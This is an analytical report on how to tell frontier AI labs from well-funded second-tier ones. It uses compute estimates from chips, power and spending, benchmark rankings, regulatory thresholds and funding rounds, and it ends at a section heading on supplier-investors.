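# Do well-funded second-tier AI labs change the pace of frontier progress? Judging from compute, funding and benchmarks

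## What counts as a frontier lab and what counts as the second tier

A frontier AI lab is a developer whose best models are at or near the highest capability reached at the time. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly fit that description. Second-tier labs have enough money to train large general models, but their best models trail the leaders'. Some are start-ups, some are divisions of large companies, such as Meta's, and some are Chinese labs that release models for anyone to download and run. Forecasters and regulators who want to know which second-tier labs affect the pace of AI progress usually have to judge from outside, using chip orders, funding rounds and test scores.

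*Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab* appeared in 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum whose members have long written about AI risk. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at all kinds of mental work.) The post argued that readers should regard Inflection, a start-up co-founded by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, as a frontier lab of similar magnitude to Meta, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. It based this on Inflection's compute (the chips it could train on), its valuation, the quality of its current models and its plans to train frontier models. One commenter had a similar view of Adept, another start-up, which took a different approach that still relied on scale. Another agreed that Inflection had the compute but found its technical paper thin, and expected the company to matter less than OpenAI, DeepMind or Meta, both in the market and in how soon AGI arrives.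 In April 2024 the author withdrew the claim because Inflection had broken up.

Of the four grounds, two are resources (compute and valuation), one is a result (the quality of current models), and one is a plan. None concerned whether Inflection had discovered methods that other labs lacked or whether its staff would stay.

### What training takes

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. An algorithm compares the prediction with what actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of fragments. The model then learns from chosen examples (fine-tuning), and after that from practice (reinforcement learning), where it attempts tasks such as repairing a program and the algorithm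 strengthens whatever tended to succeed.

A developer needs chips, training data, staff who can keep thousands of chips working on one job for months, and good methods for designing and training the network. Money buys chips fairly directly, but it is a less reliable way to get good staff and methods, as the later history of several rich start-ups shows.

Compute gets the most attention because its effect has been the most regular. Around 2020 researchers found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, provided that the network and the data grow with it. In simplified form the error is L = E + A/C^α, where C is the training compute, E is the error that no amount of training removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the error by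 about 11 per cent, and cutting it by another 11 per cent takes ten times as much compute again. Lower error has generally gone with better performance on useful tasks, though less smoothly, so labs have kept paying for ten times more compute. Better methods, known as algorithmic progress, lower the curve, so a lab can reach the same capability with less compute. This is why a poorer lab can sometimes keep up.

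The word "compute" covers two things that are easy to confuse. Training compute is a quantity: the total number of arithmetic operations that went into a model, in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Computing speed is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and belongs to a chip or a cluster of chips. Inflection had described a planned cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips as about three times the compute that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and a commenter under the LessWrong post objected that this was like confusing watts with watt-hours. A cluster has no total of its own. It reaches any total if it runs long enough:

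training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves, often about 40 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, roughly the speed of an H100, perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. They reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days and 10²⁶ in nine and a half months.

### Drawing the line by resources

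*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk.

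The European Union's AI Act has no category for frontier labs, but it has one for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, current to July 2026, a model belongs in that category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains the threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which at that time came from a handful of companies. The rule is therefore based on capability, with compute as a proxy. A recital of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" of a model's capabilities.

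Training compute is a practical legal threshold because a company can calculate it before training starts. SB 53 lists early and simple determination among the things that officials must weigh when they revise its definitions. But a fixed compute threshold describes the frontier less accurately over time. GPT-4, a model from early 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI cited in the LessWrong post. That is a fifth of the Californian threshold but twice the European one, so a developer in 2026 can cross the European threshold with half of GPT-4's compute. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Commission can amend the European figure.

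Researchers who track the industry compare whole fleets of chips instead of single training runs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) measures each fleet in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100s. The estimates cover the compute a lab can use, whoever owns it. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs, and much of Google's never reaches Google DeepMind because Google rents it out or needs it for other products. Epoch AI believes five developers had the most compute by this measure in 2025–2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models.

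Epoch AI, however, treats the frontier as broader than that list. Its rule for which developers to cover also includes those with fewer resources that are globally competitive in capabilities or technical progress, and Epoch AI gives the leading Chinese labs as an example. Strength in any one respect is therefore enough for inclusion. This makes sense for an organisation deciding whom to watch, since missing an important lab is worse than watching an unimportant one, but the rule is too broad for identifying which labs are setting the pace.

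### Drawing it by results, or by ideas

*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, sets a stricter standard. It estimates when six start-ups with famous founders will first have a frontier model, which it defines as one in the top five on a recognised index. A lab that releases nothing can still qualify if reporting and independent experts credibly establish that its model is of that class.

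An index of this kind combines many tests into one score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that measures AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. It has nine evaluations in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. One evaluation consists of 132 tasks from open-source software projects, graded on whether a maintainer would accept the change. About 60 per cent of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test material.

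Even so, "top five" is an unstable criterion. When version 5 launched, Anthropic and OpenAI held all five top places, and Google's best model came sixth with 50 points against the leader's 58. Taken literally, the criterion excluded Google from the frontier labs that day but included it three weeks later, after new releases. Counting developers instead of models would avoid this, but it would also include labs far behind the leader, since even the third-placed developer was eight points behind.

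Which labs count as frontier depends as much on the choice of tests as on the cut-off. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 in mid-October, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Two weeks later, version 5 of the ranking replaced several of the tests, and the same model was no longer in the top six. Either the older mix of tests overrated some models or the newer one underrates them, and a single ranking cannot show which.

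New methods are the hardest contribution to measure because no index records them, so a lab could contribute a good deal this way and still score poorly. Epoch AI refers to "technical progress" without explaining how to recognise it. Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. It is a looped transformer, a network that runs its intermediate results through the same layers several times instead of adding more layers. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it only 20 points but found that few models perform as well with so few active parameters. AMI Labs, which the AI pioneer Yann LeCun founded on the view that language models will not lead to human-level AI, is a clearer example. FutureSearch concedes that its measures will barely register the lab's success if LeCun is right. Crediting labs for ideas is difficult because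 most ideas fail, and outsiders often learn which ones worked only when other labs adopt them.

### The field in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models on the Intelligence Index, with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above OpenAI's previous best model. Google's Gemini 4 family comes next.

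Other rankings order the models differently. On Arena, a site where users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google's models took the first three places in the week to 22 November and Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh (IT之家, *AI大模型周榜*, 2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. Each of the three rankings has a different winner, but the winners always come from the same three companies, which is better evidence of who is at the frontier than any one score.

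The table shows the scores alongside Epoch AI's list of the developers with the most compute. Scores are from version 5 of the index unless noted. The scores for Reflection AI and Thinking Machines' larger model come from FutureSearch.

| Developer | Model | Score | Among the five with most compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | yes |
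| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | yes |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | no |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | yes |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash | 32 | no |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | no |
| Reflection AI | Beam 1.0 | 30 | no |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling | about 25 | no |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | 61 on an older version | yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | none released | none | no |

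Meta is the clearest case of a lab whose results don't match its resources. It has one of the five largest chip fleets, yet its Muse Wonder scored 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Muse Wonder Full, which Meta offers only through its coding subscription, probably does somewhat better, but it cannot have scored above 50 when version 5 came out. Muse Wonder did rank fourth on Arena, however, and an earlier Meta model stood third on the older index in September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Meta belongs at the top of the second tier because its models please users and do well on some kinds of work but fall behind on the harder tests.

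SpaceXAI has a better claim to have been at the frontier, at least briefly. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) reports that in August Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the version of the index then in use, level with OpenAI's best model and two points behind Anthropic's. By late October SpaceXAI had no model in the top six. Because a lab can leave the frontier within months, the label "frontier lab" is of little use without a date.

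Moonshot and DeepSeek show the opposite mismatch. Neither is among the five developers with the most compute, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Meta's Muse Wonder, and at the October launch it led every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests. Both labs are frontier developers under Epoch AI's rule. Neither is one when judged by the capability of its best model, though the size of Moonshot's gap may depend heavily on the tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on version 5 of the index, whereas the best open-weight model had trailed by only 3 points on the previous version. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download, and Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as one although Moonshot had not yet released its parameters. DeepSeek, whose parameters were already out, was 26 points behind on version 5, so any case for counting it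 as a frontier lab rests on its methods.

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, can't be classified by most of these measures. FutureSearch puts its funding at about $8 billion and its staff at around 50. It deliberately releases no products, so no index can rank it. Because it has no sales, it also wouldn't meet California's definition of a large frontier developer, which depends on revenue, however much compute it used. Its funding can still be compared, but it looks smaller beside the leaders' budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026. FutureSearch's central forecast for the lab's first frontier model is April 2031, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. The range is wide mostly because outsiders can see so little of the lab's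 work. Until there is some evidence of a strong model, the lab belongs in the second tier by default.

### Being at the frontier and moving it

Sorting labs this way shows whether a given lab is at the frontier, but not whether the frontier would move more slowly without it. The commenter who acknowledged Inflection's compute but doubted its effect on timelines was already making this distinction.

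The pace of the frontier is the rate at which the best available capability improves, so a lab that only matches the best doesn't change it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* measures this pace as growth in the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, another composite of many tests, and finds that growth became about 90 per cent faster in April 2024.

How long a model holds the record gives a first idea of how much difference its absence would have made. GPT-4 topped that index for roughly a year after March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. If GPT-4 had not existed and everything else had stayed the same, the best score in the world would have been lower for about a year. Without o1, it would have been lower for about three months. Removing a model that never held the record would not have changed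 the best score at any point.

A second-tier lab, even one far from the frontier, could speed up or slow down frontier progress through its effect on other labs. The measure above leaves this out because it holds everything else fixed, so it gives a second-tier lab no effect on the pace of progress, whatever the lab spent. But other labs copy a challenger's published methods, and they may release sooner or spend more because a rival is close behind. They also go without the chips and researchers that the challenger has taken, which would slow them down.

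## Estimating a lab's compute from chips, power and spending

AI companies seldom publish how much compute they have. What usually comes out is a number of chips, an amount of electrical power or the size of a bill, and a short formula turns each of them into an estimate:

seconds of training = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation)

number of chips = electrical power ÷ power needed per installed chip

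number of chips = spending per hour ÷ rental price per chip-hour

The arithmetic is easy, and most errors come from bad guesses about utilisation, chip type or price, or from comparing figures that measure different things.

### Chips: Inflection in 2023

Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* reported that the company's cluster had over 3,500 H100s in June 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Startup Builds Supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia's H100 Compute GPUs* gave the exact number as 3,584, about a sixth of the planned 22,000.

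To estimate the combined speed of the existing chips, *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab* assumed that each H100 could perform 10,000 teraFLOP/s, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. As a commenter pointed out, that is about ten times too high. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, Patel and Nishball (2024) put the peak of 100,000 H100s at 99 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, or just under 10¹⁵ each. They also found that labs reached about 40 per cent of this peak on very large training runs.

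With those numbers, 3,600 chips have an effective speed of 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They would need 14.6 million seconds, or about 170 days, to perform the estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4. The planned 22,000 chips would need about four weeks. With the post's figure, the 3,600 chips would need only a week.

The post also tried two other methods. One started from the time Inflection supposedly needed to train a model like GPT-4 and gave 6.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The other used a speed test that the cluster had finished in 11 minutes and gave 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The chip count had given 3.6 × 10¹⁹, between 15 and 55 times the other estimates, and this gap should have exposed the mistake. The corrected figure falls between the other two, though this is partly luck. The GPT-4 method assumed that Inflection would triple its cluster when it planned a sixfold increase, and the speed-test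 method depended on a guess that the test was equivalent to training GPT-2, a much older model.

By the end of the year, Inflection had trained its next model on less than a quarter of its planned 22,000 chips and was still looking forward to using the full cluster. According to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), the company used 5,000 H100s and about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly half of GPT-4's compute. At 40 per cent of the chips' 16-bit peak, this would take 58 days. However, Inflection did some of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast. Patel and Nishball put utilisation in that format at up to 35 per cent, which would shorten the run to about 33 days. A run of one to two months therefore fits the announcement.

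### Utilisation can be far below 40 per cent

When a developer publishes the size of its model and the amount of training text, anyone can estimate the compute without knowing the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text, and active parameters are those the network uses for each token. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

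Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough information to check utilisation. Reflection, an American start-up that builds open-weight models, pre-trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters, so the run required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so at full speed they would have performed 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Utilisation was therefore between 11 and 12 per cent.

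Reflection AI itself reports 21 per cent for the steady part of the run. Slower stretches early on, or a different way of counting operations, could explain the difference. An outsider who knew only the chips and dates and assumed the usual 40 per cent would have overestimated Beam's pre-training compute by a factor of three and a half.

Beam's design probably explains some of the low utilisation. It is a mixture-of-experts model, a network divided into many parts, only a few of which process each token. Beam uses fewer than one in twenty of its 501 billion parameters at a time. Such models need less arithmetic, but the chips spend more of their time passing data to each other. Utilisation also matters when comparing fleets. By peak 8-bit speed, the 6,144 chips are equivalent to about 15,500 H100s, but they did Beam's arithmetic only as fast as 4,400 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation.

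Microsoft's first large reasoning model is of the same type, so the token method also works for it. Microsoft AI (2026) gives its active parameters as 35 billion, and technical notes by Lockwood list about 33.5 trillion training tokens and 8,192 GB200 chips. The parameter and token counts give 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice Beam's pre-training compute and a third of GPT-4's total.

### Why one affordable training run misleads

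Repeating GPT-4's training on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would take 14.6 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100 in 2023 at about $3 an hour, so the run would cost about $44 million. Inflection had just raised $1.3 billion in cash and cloud credit. By this estimate, it could have paid for such a run many times over, and people understandably took it for a rival to OpenAI.

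But OpenAI had far more compute than it had used for GPT-4. Patel and Nishball estimate that it trained the model for 90 to 100 days on about 20,000 A100s, Nvidia's previous generation of chips, which together were as fast as about 6,300 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's whole fleet at around 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2023, some 16 times the GPT-4 cluster. Inflection's planned 22,000 H100s would have been three and a half times as fast as that cluster, roughly as Inflection had claimed, but less than a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. The 5,000 H100s that trained Inflection-2 were a twentieth of it.

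Labs use the rest of their chips to serve customers and to test changes for the next big run. Reflection AI tested every proposed change to Beam's design, data or number format on a series of smaller models, with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. For each change, it measured how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same error. Differences under 5 per cent were indistinguishable from noise, so finding a real improvement could take many runs. Every few rounds, Reflection combined the successful changes, trained the next larger model with them and started again from there. The compute figure for the final model doesn't include any of these experiments.

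Pre-training also accounts for a shrinking share of the compute used to make a model. Beam's main stretch of reinforcement learning occupied about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, more than twice the chip-time of its pre-training. For every chip that updated the model, between four and five others generated its practice attempts. The formula of six operations per parameter per token covers only pre-training, so for recent models it can miss most of the chip-time.

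The size of a lab's chip fleet is a better guide to its research capacity than the cost of its best-known model, because a fleet estimate covers failed experiments as well as that model's training run.

### Power: OpenAI

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert this into a number of chips, we need to know how much power each chip uses once installed, which is much more than the chip's own rating. An H100 draws 700 watts. According to Patel and Nishball, its share of the server's processors, network cards and power supplies adds another 575. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for storage and network switches, which brings the total to about 1,450 watts.

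If OpenAI had only H100s, 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million of them. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s, so 1.9 gigawatts would run a fleet of only GB200s equivalent to 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI's real fleet is a mixture, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year matched what Nvidia was selling, with a delay of up to two quarters for installation.

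Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI's fleet is 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. It gets the interval by repeatedly drawing each uncertain input at random from a plausible range and recording how the result varies. One uncertainty is whether OpenAI's power figure covers only the computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. A whole data centre can need 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its computing equipment. Epoch AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI meant the whole building, in which case the fleet would be just over a million H100-equivalents.

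The spending formula provides a check that doesn't depend on the power figures. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. An annual total reflects the average fleet during the year, which is much smaller than the December fleet if the company is growing fast. If spending grew smoothly, it had reached a rate of about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate from spending is 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The central estimate corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100-equivalent per hour.

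The close agreement is reassuring because the power figures came from OpenAI and the spending figures from press reports. The methods agree less closely for the end of 2024, when the power estimate is 384,000 and the spending estimate is 506,000, although the intervals overlap. Epoch AI relies on the power estimate because OpenAI gave its capacity for a specific date, while the spending method has to infer the date.

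### The other four large fleets

Epoch AI has made similar estimates for four other developers, mostly from weaker evidence. All figures are in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
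| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | company statements about two sites |

The compute estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were at two campuses near Memphis, and its parent company, SpaceX, has disclosed much of what they contain. Google DeepMind's interval is so wide that outsiders can't tell whether it or OpenAI had more compute.

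Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 69 per cent of them, or 3.4 million, were installed and running. Google's finance chief has said that the cloud business accounts for around half of the company's machine-learning compute. Some of that half also counts as DeepMind's, because the cloud business sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half. That is 46 per cent overall, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

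The estimate for Meta works the same way. The company owned 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.7 million were running, and its AI lab had perhaps 52 per cent of the running chips plus a little rented capacity. Meta uses much of the rest to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Epoch AI calls its estimate of the split "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'", but an outsider would probably struggle to do better for a lab that shares chips with a large advertising business.

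The Anthropic figure is the most doubtful because it is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI converts this at 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, less than for an all-Nvidia fleet because about half of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's less efficient Trainium2 chips. Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure. It reportedly paid $2.5 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it reached a rate of nearly $11 billion a year by December 2025. At OpenAI's implied price of $1.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, that would rent only about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

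The two figures match if Anthropic was paying about $1 an hour, which is possible because Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper than Nvidia's. Spending may also have risen steeply late in the year. A total near a million is plausible, since one Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic already held about 470,000 H100-equivalents and Anthropic rented many other chips from Amazon and Google. Still, the central estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

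### Spending: Reflection AI's lease

Start-ups rarely disclose their power capacity, but the press tends to report their leases. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported that Reflection would pay SpaceXAI $150 million a month from July 2026 for GB300 chips and other hardware at Colossus 2, the newer of the two Memphis campuses. A month has about 730 hours, so the rent is roughly $205,000 an hour. This pays for about 100,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each, or about 70,000 at $3.

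Three estimates of the hourly price per H100-equivalent fall in the lower half of the $2 to $3 range. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. For GB300s, a survey that Epoch AI cites found an hourly price of $3.96 in August 2025, or $1.57 per H100-equivalent. If that price has risen as fast as the H100's, it is now about $2.20 per H100-equivalent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median posted price of the newest chips at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, which for a GB300 would also be a little over $2 per H100-equivalent. This median is weaker evidence, because large customers negotiate their own prices and the group of chips includes a consumer graphics card.

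SpaceX seems to charge much more than this. Google agreed to pay it $920 million a month for 110,000 chips from October 2026. Epoch AI presumes that these chips are the same generation as Reflection's and counts them as about 280,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), so Google's price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Reflection's payments would cover only about 46,000 H100-equivalents, or 18,000 GB300s. The true figure is probably nearer to 46,000 than to 100,000, because a deal with the same supplier in the same year is better evidence than a market average. Reflection may also be paying extra for flexibility, since either side can end its contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months, and that would make the figure lower still.

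The Beam run is consistent with the lower figure but doesn't prove it. Reflection had at least 10,500 GB300s, about 27,000 H100-equivalents, and would have had more for experiments and other work. It also has a second supplier, Nebius. The Next Web's *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius* (2026) describes a contract for GB300s through 2029, worth more than $1 billion. Spread evenly over three and a half years, $1 billion would add between 7,000 and 16,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the price.

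Comparing spending directly avoids the question of price. The two contracts cost Reflection about $2.1 billion a year, which is about 4 per cent of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified his company would spend on compute in 2026. Beam accounted for a modest part of Reflection's spending. Even at the price Google pays, pre-training and the main stretch of reinforcement learning together used about $120 million worth of chip-time, less than one month's payment on the SpaceXAI lease.

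### Common errors and how they show

**Announced and operating chips.** An announcement that uses the future tense or gives a start date usually describes chips that aren't running yet. Thinking Machines has a deal with Nvidia for at least a gigawatt of chips, but deliveries begin only in early 2027, and FutureSearch's central forecast for the end of 2028 is 0.9 gigawatts, with a range of 0.15 to 1.8. Safe Superintelligence has priority access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, which the two companies expect to increase the lab's compute tenfold. FutureSearch forecasts 0.29 gigawatts for it, with a range of 0.06 to 1.09. Chips also take time to install after delivery, and the cloud company CoreWeave at one time needed about three months. Reflection's chips at Colossus 2 only came online in June 2026, according to FutureSearch (2026), so they can't have contributed to the lab's earlier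 work.

**Owned and rented chips.** The same building can be counted in both the owner's and the renter's totals. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at its two campuses in mid-2026, but Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's own lab could use only 1.1 million because Anthropic was renting the rest. Leases to Google and Reflection reduce that number further. Inflection's chips could have been double-counted in the same way in 2023, because CoreWeave owned at least some of them and both companies announced the cluster's results.

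Compute figures for "Google" or "Meta" almost always cover the whole company, not just its AI lab. Using them for the labs would have roughly tripled the estimate of Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 and more than doubled the estimate for Meta's lab. Company statements about the lab's priority don't help much. Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but nobody outside Meta knows how many people it counts as researchers.

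An estimate of all the chips a company uses includes those that serve its customers as well as those used for research. About half of OpenAI's computing bill in 2025, or around 900,000 H100-equivalents, went to research and development. A start-up with few customers can put nearly all its compute into research, so the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in total compute. If OpenAI keeps the same split in 2026, Reflection's spending is about 8 per cent of OpenAI's research compute, compared with 4 per cent of its total. It is also unclear which chips to count as OpenAI's. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including those chips could increase the estimate of OpenAI's fleet by up to a quarter.

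Two accurate figures for a cluster's speed can differ by a factor of four. Chip makers often quote a doubled speed that applies only if half the numbers in the calculation are zeros, which isn't the case in ordinary training. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the figure again. Dividing the advertised speed by the number of chips exposes the discrepancy. For example, Tom's Hardware gave the 22,000 H100s a 16-bit peak of 43.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ per chip and twice the figure that Patel and Nishball use. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids the problem.

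OpenAI's fleet has grown about fourfold each year, so a compute figure is of little use without a date. Reflection's lease would have amounted to between half and all of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023. Thinking Machines has ordered a gigawatt, which with today's chips would power about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, as many as Anthropic had at the end of 2025. That estimate uses SemiAnalysis' figure of 24,000 GB300s for 50 megawatts. But OpenAI expects to have more than ten gigawatts in 2027, according to an internal forecast that Epoch AI cites.

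## What a funding round shows and what it does not

A chip estimate gives a lab's computing power at one date. Funding indicates how much more the lab could buy, and it is easier to look up because start-ups tend to announce their rounds. The headline total can mislead because it may combine cash with credit and with money that investors will pay only under certain conditions. Even a large total may cover only a few weeks of a leading lab's spending.

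### Inflection and Anthropic in 2023

In June 2023 Inflection raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and others. This brought its total funding to $1.525 billion, according to insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs*. The news site OODA Loop reported that the round valued the company at $4 billion.

Anthropic's funding and valuation were similar to Inflection's. It had closed a $450 million round a few weeks earlier, with Google among the investors, according to Orrick's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research* (2023). In all it had raised about $1.45 billion. *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab* put the two companies in the same class partly because of Inflection's valuation, and the figures supported that comparison. OpenAI had much more money than either. Fast Company Middle East put its valuation at around $27 billion and its backing at more than $10 billion, nearly all from Microsoft.

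Anthropic's and Inflection's fundraising diverged within months. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google agreed in October to invest up to $2 billion. Together these investments could total more than the $5 billion Anthropic had hoped to raise over two years, according to a pitch deck that Fast Company Middle East described. Inflection closed no further round before Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to the filing for its stock market listing, cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is nearly a hundred times its total in mid-2023.

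Adept had the same problem with less money. It raised $65 million in 2022 and $350 million in March 2023, and the $415 million total was enough to start training large models but not to continue. When its founders left for Amazon in June 2024, the company said that building its own general models alongside its product would have meant devoting much of its attention to fundraising.

For these three companies, the next funding round was a better guide than the previous one. Investors in a later round have usually seen another year of results, including sales figures and unreleased models that outsiders can't examine. But three cases are weak evidence, and funding also helps a company succeed, as it did in part for Anthropic. Amazon's investment came only six months before Inflection's break-up, so it would have given a forecaster only a little warning.

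### Cash, credit and promises

Inflection's $1.3 billion was a mixture of cash and cloud credit, in proportions the company never published. Like cash, credit pays for compute, but only from one supplier and at that supplier's prices, and it doesn't pay salaries. Credit therefore belongs in an estimate of how much a lab can train, but not in an estimate of how long the company can survive.

Conditional commitments need more caution. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent under which OpenAI could receive up to $100 billion, in instalments tied to the gigawatts of Nvidia systems it installed (NVIDIA, 2025). They planned at least ten gigawatts, or up to $10 billion per gigawatt. Adding the full $100 billion to OpenAI's funding on the day of the announcement would have counted money that depended on data centres not yet built.

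A funding round's total can also include money that investors had committed earlier. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of this, including $5 billion from Amazon. For anyone who had already counted those commitments, the May round adds only $50 billion.

### When the supplier is the investor

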